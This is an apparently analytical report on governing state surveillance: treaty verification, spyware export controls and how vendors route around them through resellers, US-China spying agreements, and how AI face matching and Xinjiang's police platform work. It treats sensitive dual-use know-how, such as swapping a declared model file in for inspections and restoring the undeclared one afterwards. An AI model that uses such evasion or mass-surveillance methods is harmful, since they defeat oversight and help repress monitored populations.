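A surveillance treaty built on the general-purpose criterion would allow cameras, databases and AI models but forbid certain uses of them. A city could use number-plate cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre, but not to record who goes to union meetings.

The United States and China would first have to agree on which purposes of surveillance to permit. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a fairly narrow exception because police have little use for most of them. Law enforcement is one of the main purposes of surveillance, so the same exception would permit most of what the rule was meant to restrict. The quantity of data a government holds would also be a poor guide to its purpose. A tonne of sarin is more than any research requires, but a government may need a photograph of every adult to issue passports.

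Schedules would have to list functions more than equipment. The strictest schedule might cover software that infers people's ethnicity from their faces and alerts the police. A middle schedule could cover searches for a face or voice among millions of records, and systems that combine a person's travel, payments and phone location in one file. Ordinary cameras and general image-recognition models would belong in the lowest schedule. Thresholds could be based on the number of people in a database, the number of live camera feeds connected to it or the number of searches it handles in a day.

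Each declaration would have to name the system's operator, the databases it can reach, the model version it runs, the people who may search it and the rules for adding someone to a watchlist. That information would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. If a state declared a system it used for espionage, it would reveal its access to a rival's records and lose that access. Sales abroad would be easier to declare, since they leave a record in contracts and shipments.

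Even an accurate declaration could be out of date the same day. Converting a chemical plant takes time and leaves residues, but an AI model is a file that an operator can replace without changing the cameras or servers. With 48 hours' notice of an inspection, the operator could install the declared version over a network and restore the undeclared one after the inspectors left. The operator could also add ten thousand names to a watchlist without changing the software.

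Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the declared file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it on their next visit. A match would show that the declared file was there on both days, but not what other software had run in between. A treaty also could not ban all changes to the software, because operators need to fix security flaws.

Managed access would make inspecting a surveillance centre harder, because the host could log off the computers that hold nearly everything the inspectors came to see. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still examine the pipes, the waste and the stores after the host logs off its computers.

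## Export controls on surveillance technology, 1996 to 2026

A government can refuse to supply surveillance technology to a rival even if it cannot inspect the rival's systems. Governments coordinate such refusals through supplier clubs, whose members agree on a list of sensitive goods but decide under their own laws whether to license a particular sale. Unlike the parties to a treaty between rivals, the countries that concern the members usually have no say in the list and promise nothing in return.

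### From a Western embargo to a voluntary list

From 1950 the United States and its allies ran an embargo on the Soviet bloc, and soon on China, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could block another's sale of a listed item to an embargoed country. Despite these strict rules, in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools and their controls, which helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

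CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wasil and colleagues describe the arrangement as much looser than CoCom. Its members meet each year in Vienna and agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. They also tell each other about transfers and some refused licences. There are no inspections, and each government decides how to apply the lists. Guest, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, notes that the arrangement does not ban exports but means companies must obtain licences.

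China has never joined Wassenaar, but Russia was a founding member and can veto changes to the lists. Russia has impeded updates since its invasion of Ukraine, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. They still took some decisions in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*.

### What the 2013 items covered

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters in Cairo found an offer to sell FinFisher spyware to Egypt's secret police. In Tripoli, reporters found a French system for monitoring Libya's internet traffic. Human rights groups pressed for controls, and France and Britain proposed them, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list.

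One item dealt with "intrusion software", which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) shows that the definition leaves out some ordinary products, including software for tracking lost devices.

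The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company therefore needed a licence to export the console from which police send spyware to a phone. The copy on the phone was exempt, so a victim who crossed a border would not unknowingly export a controlled item.

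The other item covered systems for watching internet traffic on a "carrier class" network, such as a national backbone. A system needed a licence only if it extracted and indexed the content of messages, searched it by personal details such as a name or email address, and mapped a person's contacts. Burns (2013), an American export lawyer, thought members would probably interpret "carrier class" in different ways. A supplier could also avoid the control by leaving out one function, such as contact mapping. Neither item covered street cameras or facial recognition.

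### Why security researchers objected

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that shows how an attacker could use the flaw, and sends it to the program's maker with an explanation. The exploit might count as intrusion software because it defeats the device's protections, and the explanation might count as technology for developing it. The researcher might therefore need an export licence to warn a maker abroad. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that the new item implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

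The dispute peaked in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department's export-control office published a draft rule to put the items into American law (Bureau of Industry and Security 2015). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and other organisations filed joint comments warning that the draft would harm security research and testing tools (EFF 2015). The groups agreed that surveillance exports had contributed to human rights abuses and suggested ways to narrow the rule. That September, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it found the export rules too complicated.

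The United States dropped the draft and asked the other members to change the text. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", a narrower description of what an attacker's console does. In December 2017 they also exempted technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, along with software that only delivers authorised updates. The US version of the intrusion-software controls did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

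The 2017 exemptions depend on purpose, as the chemical and biological weapons bans do. A researcher can send an exploit without a licence to the company that can fix the flaw, but may need one to send the same file to a foreign spyware vendor. Purpose is somewhat easier to judge for an export than for a system already in use, because a licensing officer can ask who the customer is and read the contract. The officer still has to rely on what the exporter and the customer say about how the software will be used.

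### Evidence of an effect on sales

No reliable public figures exist for spyware sales before and after 2013, so the evidence comes from individual companies. FinFisher is the strongest evidence that export controls had an effect. German prosecutors investigated its makers for selling to Turkey without a licence, the business went into insolvency in 2022, and the prosecutors charged four former executives in 2023.

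Other sellers found ways round the rules. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) summarises an Atlantic Council study of the resellers who connect spyware firms to customers. According to the study, the Israeli spyware maker Quadream founded a reseller called InReach in 2017 solely to sell its product outside Israel and avoid EU export controls. In 2021 Bangladesh bought surveillance technology through a chain that began with Passitora, a reseller for the makers of Predator spyware. Passitora sold the product to a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. The market includes more than 500 companies and other entities in more than 40 countries, by the study's count.

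A licence requirement also cannot stop a sale that the government wants. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that Israeli export law refers directly to the current Wassenaar list. Israeli officials could have refused to license exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group, but they approved sales to several governments that used it against journalists and activists.

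British intelligence has estimated that about 100 countries have bought some kind of commercial intrusion tool. The controls have probably made some sales slower and more expensive, and they helped bring down at least one vendor, but they have not kept the technology scarce.

### Xinjiang and the Entity List

The United States also controls exports to named buyers through its Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* added 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The government accused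 all 28 of involvement in human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, including mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance".

The decision requires a licence from anyone who supplies a listed organisation with items covered by American export law, including companies in other countries that re-export them. Officials refuse applications by default, but consider them case by case for a few products, mainly protective and detection equipment. The decision does not forbid Hikvision to sell cameras, in China or anywhere else. A committee of American departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

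The listing embarrassed the companies and complicated their research ties and fundraising. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime (WorldECR 2019). Megvii let its application to sell shares in Hong Kong lapse in 2020. SenseTime went public there in December 2021, after a separate American ban on investment delayed the sale. The listing did not cripple Hikvision, which had a huge home market. Its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023, though it might have grown faster without the listing. The Xinjiang police could still buy from Chinese suppliers, and there is no good evidence that the listing led them to reduce surveillance.

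### European exporters and American buyers

The European Union's dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, binds exporters in every member state. It includes a rule for cyber-surveillance products that are not on any control list. If national authorities tell an exporter that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that discovers this risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule applies to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it is more likely to cover phone spyware than an ordinary street camera.

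The regulation names no companies, and national governments still issue the licences. The Greek government acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. The EU has become better at extending its control list when Wassenaar is deadlocked. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), it has added EU-only entries since 2025, after reports that Russia was blocking controls on emerging technologies. But these entries mainly cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers.

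President Biden's executive order of March 2023 limits demand for commercial spyware by barring federal agencies from using products that pose significant security risks to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. The order does not bind state police forces or foreign buyers, and it does not restrict hacking tools that the American government makes itself. It names no companies, though the Commerce Department had added two Israeli vendors, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List in 2021.

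These measures hurt the two companies without putting either out of business. Candiru hired an American law firm to seek its removal from the Entity List. In April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners acquired Candiru in a $30 million deal, reportedly to get around the sanctions (Panagiotopoulos 2026, *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*). Paragon, a vendor that promoted itself as ethical, signed a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2024, which the agency reactivated in 2025 for drug-trafficking cases. Also in 2025, a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists led Paragon to drop its Italian customers. The order does not rule out such purchases, because it restricts only spyware that officials judge to be risky.

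### A voluntary code for the spyware trade

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set standards for commercial hacking tools. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) recommends that governments consider the risk of internal repression when they license exports, limit each export to a specific user and a lawful purpose, and have independent oversight of their own use of hacking tools. The code is voluntary, and many of its clauses commit governments only to "exploring opportunities". Twenty-seven states support it, including the United States but not China or Israel.

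On 11 November 2026 governments endorsed a companion set of guidelines for companies, described in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

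Only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed the guidelines (Dnews, *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*). Twelve of them also support the 2025 code. The code's other 15 supporters did not endorse the guidelines, among them Greece, where Predator's makers had operated. Campaigners had asked for compulsory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable misused software. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out either document (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

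Some critics also think the process makes spyware respectable. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) quotes Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, as saying that the process moved governments from "a denialism of use to an embrace of use". Her concern is reasonable, since the code accepts that governments will buy these tools. But a code that rejected all government use would probably have lost the support of the states whose purchasing and licensing decisions matter most. The process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves, so even full compliance would not restrict much of American and Chinese espionage.

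### How China answers

American officials gave human rights reasons for the 2019 Xinjiang listings. China's foreign ministry called the listings interference in China's internal affairs and told Washington to withdraw them. China could also see them alongside a growing set of restrictions on its technology industry, including the later controls on AI chips. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China.

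China now uses export controls too. In July 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, a day after the EU put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies on its Russia sanctions list. *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the official aims as protecting national security and fulfilling "international non-proliferation obligations". A commerce ministry spokesperson said more bluntly that China had acted "in response to the E.U.'s egregious actions", according to Associated Press' *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities in retaliation* (2026). China's response was another trade restriction, which does nothing to reduce surveillance by either side.

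Export controls work best when the countries applying them make most of what a buyer needs. Western governments can slow a Chinese surveillance company by withholding chips, and they can make universities and investors wary of it. They can't deny cameras to a country that makes its own, and a sustained embargo gives that country a reason to replace foreign parts. When the United States added Xinjiang police bureaus to the Entity List in 2019, it also set no conditions for removing them and offered China nothing in return for changing its policy in the region.

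China does join supplier clubs when the spread of a technology threatens it. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports. Commercial spyware might eventually give it a similar motive, because foreign governments can buy spyware and use it against Chinese officials. Biden's order was partly a response to the same danger to American officials. In 2023, US officials said they suspected or had confirmed that spyware had targeted at least 50 US government personnel abroad.

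## What the United States and China have agreed about spying, 2001 to 2025

Most agreements between the United States and China about spying on each other concern safety, such as how close a fighter may fly to a reconnaissance aircraft or whom to call after an accident. Only one, which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015, ruled out a kind of spying.

### A collision near Hainan

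On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, a propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres off the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3's 24 crew members made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days.

China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) finds it more likely that the fighter's pilot, Wang, misjudged a close pass meant to intimidate the crew. The United States had formally protested about such interceptions in December 2000 and had a video from January 2001 of the same fighter flying about six metres from an American aircraft.

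President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and an end to reconnaissance flights along China's coast. The United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it did not accept blame for the collision. The flights resumed on 7 May, less than four weeks after the crew went home. A chartered Russian cargo plane later returned the EP-3 in pieces. China billed the United States for about $1 million and rejected the US offer of $34,567.

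By then an accident had given Chinese technicians weeks to study the aircraft, a kind of access that no government would willingly give an inspector. An American damage assessment, which Edward Snowden later leaked, found that the crew had smashed equipment and thrown papers out of a hatch but left a good deal of classified material aboard.

A 1998 maritime safety agreement had already given the two armed forces a forum for such incidents, but China refused to use it and put its foreign ministry in charge of the talks. In March 2009, Chinese vessels crowded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American ship that was tracking submarines in the South China Sea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" and proposed one like the 1972 Soviet-American Incidents at Sea agreement.

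The Soviet precedent fitted only partly, because Moscow had accepted surveillance at sea, while China objects to the surveillance itself. China claims that foreign forces need its consent to gather intelligence in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and most other naval powers say that a coastal state controls the fish and minerals in that zone but not foreign military flights above it. Chinese naval ships operated in the American zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2013 and 2014. The National Interest's *MOUs* took this as an early sign that China's position might be changing, but China has not formally changed it.

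### The memoranda of 2014

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter brought its wingtip within about six metres of an American P-8 patrol aircraft off Hainan, then rolled over the top of it. That November the two defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet and one on notifying each other of major military activities.

The memorandum on encounters restated safety rules that both countries had already accepted. According to *The National Interest*, American crews therefore did not have to change anything they did, and the memorandum included no way to enforce the rules. The notification memorandum (US Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, 2014) is voluntary, and either side can end it by writing to the other. It is also narrower than its title suggests, since its original annexes covered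 briefings on published defence policy and invitations to watch exercises, and neither required a warning before a reconnaissance flight.

The United States and China added annexes on air encounters and crisis calls in September 2015, a week before Xi's visit to Washington. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) reports that aircrews were to follow civil aviation rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" and to avoid rude language and gestures. The air annex encouraged crews to talk to each other by radio but did not require it.

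Kraska and Pedrozo, who taught at the US Naval War College, argue in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016) that the annex on air-to-air encounters was worse than no agreement. International law already required both countries to fly with "due regard" for other aircraft, and the annex repeated that duty but replaced "shall" with "should". It also told intercepted aircraft to avoid reckless manoeuvres, which seemed to support China's version of the 2001 collision. The objection to the wording is fair, but they also say that China understood its obligations and chose to ignore them. If so, firmer wording would probably not have helped much.

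Later events suggest that orders from political leaders matter more than the written rules. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions in two years, more than in the previous decade. After Xi met President Biden that November, American commanders reported far fewer, although the rules had not changed.

### A balloon and a refused call

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and Canada and then across the United States. The United States said it carried surveillance equipment, and China called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon later said it believed the balloon had not collected intelligence over the country, partly because of American countermeasures.

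Ratner (2023), a senior Pentagon official, said in Senate testimony that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart immediately after the shootdown. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to DT Next's *China says refused US call because atmosphere not 'proper'*.

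The crisis-call annex allowed for such a refusal. Under the version the US Department of Defense signed, the side that receives a request should answer in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". The American view, which dates back to the 1963 link with Moscow, is that rivals need a hotline most when relations are worst. Chinese strategists often worry that a reliable hotline would make the United States more willing to operate close to China, so that answering a call would reward the behaviour that caused the crisis.

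### What international law leaves open

If the balloon was under Chinese control, its legal status was as clear as the U-2's. The law on espionage in general is much less clear. No general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime, and most governments punish foreign spies while sending out their own. International law does restrict some spying methods. For example, diplomats must obey their host's laws, and a foreign ship that gathers intelligence within 12 nautical miles of the coast loses its right of innocent passage.

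The law is least settled for hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of international lawyers published in 2017, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method a state uses might be unlawful. Its experts could not agree on whether remotely copying data from a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. Obama and Xi therefore could not promise to obey an existing rule against hacking and had to choose which hacking to rule out.

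### Pressure before the summit

By 2013 American officials and security companies were accusing the Chinese army of stealing designs and business plans to help Chinese firms. Obama planned to raise this with Xi at a meeting in California that June. In the days before the meeting, newspapers published the first documents from Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency. Snowden also said that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing and Chinese mobile phone companies. Documents published in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The NSA was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and wanted to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them.

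Chinese officials said that the United States was accusing others of what it did itself. American officials answered that governments spy for national security, but that stealing a company's secrets to help its competitors is different. In January 2014 Obama put this distinction into a presidential directive, which allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. The distinction suited the United States, whose companies already led in many of the technologies worth stealing. But it is a real one, and American agencies had reason to keep to it, since passing a stolen design to one American firm would have angered the others.

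In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including US Steel and the nuclear engineering firm Westinghouse. None of the officers stood trial. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into its personnel office. They took background-check files on about 21.5 million people, including federal employees' accounts of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Officials privately blamed China. It was the largest known loss of personal data to a foreign government at the time. The promise that followed did not cover this kind of theft.

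In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly used stolen secrets. In late August, American officials told reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks (Reuters, *U.S., Chinese officials meet on cyber security issues*, 2015). On 16 September, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). Xi arrived in the United States the following week.

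### The promise of September 2015

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report on their investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review this cooperation, and there would be a hotline for urgent cases. The two countries would also continue to discuss norms for how states behave online. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the cyber clauses of the White House summary.

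Each condition in the sentence about theft narrowed what it prohibited. A government could still hack another government, an army or a political party. It could hack a company to learn about a weapon, watch the company's customers or prepare for trade talks. It could even take a trade secret if the aim was not to help a business. The word "knowingly" allowed a government to deny responsibility for contractors who hacked companies on the side.

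Obama called the result a "common understanding" and said he might still impose sanctions (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). Britain obtained the same promise from Xi in October, and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted almost identical words. Australia and Canada followed in 2017.

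### Fewer break-ins

The best public evidence on compliance comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a report by the American security company FireEye. It counts 262 break-ins to organisations' networks from early 2013 to June 2016 by 72 hacking groups that FireEye believed worked from China or served Chinese state interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

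The monthly number of compromised networks rose from about 60 in February 2013 to more than 70 in April 2014, then fell to 40 by July 2015 and below five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. On these figures, nearly half of the fall came before the two presidents made their promise. Still, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that some American security executives and government advisers thought at the time that China was keeping its word.

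To explain the fall in Chinese hacking, FireEye pointed to political and military reforms in China, the exposure of Chinese hacking, and unprecedented action by the US government. Xi was fighting corruption in the army, which probably made it riskier for officers to sell stolen secrets privately, and at the end of 2015 he moved its hackers into a new force. American officials preferred to credit the 2014 indictments. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, the prosecutor who oversaw them, gave this explanation. The fall began at about the right time for all of these explanations, so its timing doesn't favor the indictments over the others.

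Better concealment could also account for some of it. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier. In the following years, much of the work passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers were generally more careful.

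The count also included every kind of target, while the promise covered only theft for commercial gain. Lawfare points out that Chinese groups still broke into American semiconductor, technology and healthcare firms after the summit. FireEye could see that someone had entered the networks, but not who received the files. China most likely cut back easily detected commercial hacking for a year or two. The promise probably helped by giving Xi a way to avoid sanctions over hacking he already had reasons to control, but the figures do not show how much of the decline it caused.

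### Indictments in 2018 and Salt Typhoon

The improvement did not last. The Trump administration held one ministerial meeting with China in October 2017, at which both sides repeated the 2015 promise, and then let the meetings lapse. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security. They allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients around the world. The indictment also accused them of hacking more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in the United States and of stealing personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise, and Britain agreed. China denied it. If the charges are true, the same hackers carried out both the commercial theft that the promise banned and spying that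 it permitted, such as the theft of the Navy records.

The largest Chinese espionage campaign to become public since then probably did not break the promise. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The group took records of whom large numbers of people had called, many of them in the Washington area, and listened to some calls. Its targets included politicians. It also reached the systems that the companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned which suspected spies the FBI was watching. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in about 80 countries. The United States imposed sanctions on a company in Sichuan for its part in the campaign, but could not point to a promise that China had broken.

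China has begun to publish accusations of its own. In 2022 its national computer-virus centre accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military aerospace research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA employees and accused them of attacking the systems of that year's Asian Winter Games. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. The Chinese reports give less technical evidence that outsiders can check than American indictments usually do, and Washington neither confirms nor denies such operations. Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA spies on China, but none of the three accusations concerns theft for an American company.

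### Why the promise was easy to make

The agreement did not require the United States to give up anything its own directive allowed. China had always denied stealing secrets for its companies, so it could promise not to without admitting anything. Neither side had to let in inspectors or stop spying on the other's government. China agreed mainly because it faced the threat of sanctions just before a state visit, which is a weaker basis for an agreement than mutual fear of the same weapon. The United States could not credibly threaten to steal Chinese trade secrets in return, because it had no state companies to give them to. By 2018 it had imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology, and the threat of a few sanctions on hackers no longer gave China much reason to hold back.

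A victim can usually tell which files a hacker copied, but the rule depended on why the hacker's government wanted them. A jet-engine blade design is useful for both bombers and airliners, and in China a state-owned company may build the engines for both. The commercial purpose may become clear only years later, when a competing product goes on sale, and even then the competitor can say its engineers developed it independently.

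The strongest proof of purpose in these years came from the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, rather than from computer networks. Xu had been recruiting employees of Western aviation companies to obtain their engine technology. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and American investigators read his messages and diary in the online backups of his phones. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Governments seldom get evidence like this, and it tends to come from espionage or police work. The main way for the United States to check whether China was keeping a promise about spying was therefore to spy on the Chinese agencies bound by it.

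A rule about targets would be easier to check than one about purpose. If both governments promised not to steal personnel or medical records in bulk, the victim of a theft could see that it had occurred, though it would still have to establish who was responsible. Such a rule would also limit one source of data for AI-enabled surveillance, because software can match stolen files with travel records and faces. But neither government has shown much interest in giving up such data. James Clapper, then the director of US national intelligence, said in June 2015 that the United States would not have hesitated if it had had the same opportunity as those who stole the personnel files.

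## How AI changed surveillance in China and the United States, 2017 to 2026

The software that matches stolen files with travel records and faces can also help police watch their own country's residents. In April 2017 the Pentagon started a project to search drone video automatically. That July, China published a national plan that gave AI an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

### From a face to a file

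Cities had street cameras for decades, but somebody had to watch the tapes. Face matching removes most of that work. The software finds a face in a picture, and a neural network turns it into a list of several hundred numbers. The network's makers train it on millions of photographs until it gives similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To identify a stranger, the software compares the new list with lists made from passport or police photographs and reports a match when two are similar enough to meet a threshold set by the operator. A looser threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly matches more people.

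Gait matching does much the same with the outline of someone walking, over several frames of video. It can work from behind or when the person is too far away for the face to be clear, though a heavy coat or a sore knee changes the outline. Watrix, a Chinese company that sells gait-matching software, claimed in 2018 that its product was 94 percent accurate at up to 50 metres.

A match gives the police a name or an identity number, which they can use to look up hotel stays, phone records, number plates and bank accounts. If two databases have no number in common, software can estimate from names, addresses and dates whether two entries belong to the same person. Other programs rank people for attention, using either fixed rules or a score learned from past cases. A score learned from police records partly reflects whom the police chose to stop in the past. If officers search people with high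 scores more often, they will find more on those people, which can make the score look more accurate than it is.

Since 2023, agencies have also had language models that can read and summarise ordinary writing. A language model may catch a complaint phrased as a joke, which a keyword filter misses. It can also translate a thousand messages and condense them into a page for an analyst. Its mistakes are harder to spot than a bad face match. An officer can check a face match by comparing two photographs, but checking a summary means reading the original messages, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

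### A thousand wrong alerts

If cameras in a railway station scan a million faces against a watchlist and the software wrongly matches 0.1 percent of them, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts. If 20 people on the list walk through and the software catches 18, only 18 of about 1,018 alerts, or fewer than 2 in 100, will be correct.

False matches also increase with the length of the watchlist. Software with a one-in-ten-million chance of error in each comparison would wrongly match about 0.1 percent of passers-by against a list of 10,000 names. With 100,000 names, it would wrongly match about 1 percent, or 10,000 in every million. Error rates also differ between ethnic groups, which an average doesn't show. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching programs and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups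 than for others.

The harm from a false facial recognition match depends on how the police respond. If an officer checks the match and apologises, the person loses a few minutes. But in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false match and held him for about 30 hours.

### The Xinjiang police platform

The best evidence on Chinese policing software comes from a phone app that police in Xinjiang use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the region's main surveillance systems. Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and, with a security company in Berlin, spent about a year reverse engineering it to find out what instructions officers received through it. It published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

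The platform gathers data from face-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers over wifi, checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. Officers use the app to add details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The platform then flags people for them to investigate. Reasons included using an unusual amount of electricity, driving a car registered to somebody else, and leaving one's home district without permission. The app also prompted officers to check phones for any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

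Many of these triggers seem to have been simple rules, such as investigating when the driver is not the registered owner. The code on the phone could not show everything the central system did, so that system may have used more elaborate scoring. The harm in Xinjiang came from combining records on a whole population and ordering officers to act on the results, and it did not depend on advanced AI. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019), a summary of the findings, says the government had subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

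In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin from Xinjiang. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. China called the leaked documents fabrications, but the figures are consistent with what the app's code shows about how the platform worked.

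### Cameras and censors across China

Xinjiang is an extreme case. Elsewhere, two national programmes have paid for most police cameras: Skynet, which began in cities in 2005, and Sharp Eyes, which from 2015 extended coverage to smaller towns and villages. Local governments buy the equipment, so their tender notices are a good source on what they wanted. The notices are less reliable as evidence of what worked, because a county may order a face-matching system without having the staff or network to run it.

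The research firm IHS Markit estimated that in 2018 China had about 350 million surveillance cameras, one for every 4.1 people, and the United States had about 70 million, one for every 4.6. These figures include cameras in shops and offices, which account for most of the American total. The two countries differ more in how many cameras the police can search together than in how many they have per person.

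Language models have given censors and police new tools. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described an unprotected online database of 133,000 Chinese texts that a language model was meant to sort by political sensitivity. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt local police. That October OpenAI said it had banned an account, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool to warn police when Uyghurs travelled. The tool, which may never have been built, would have compared transport bookings with police records.

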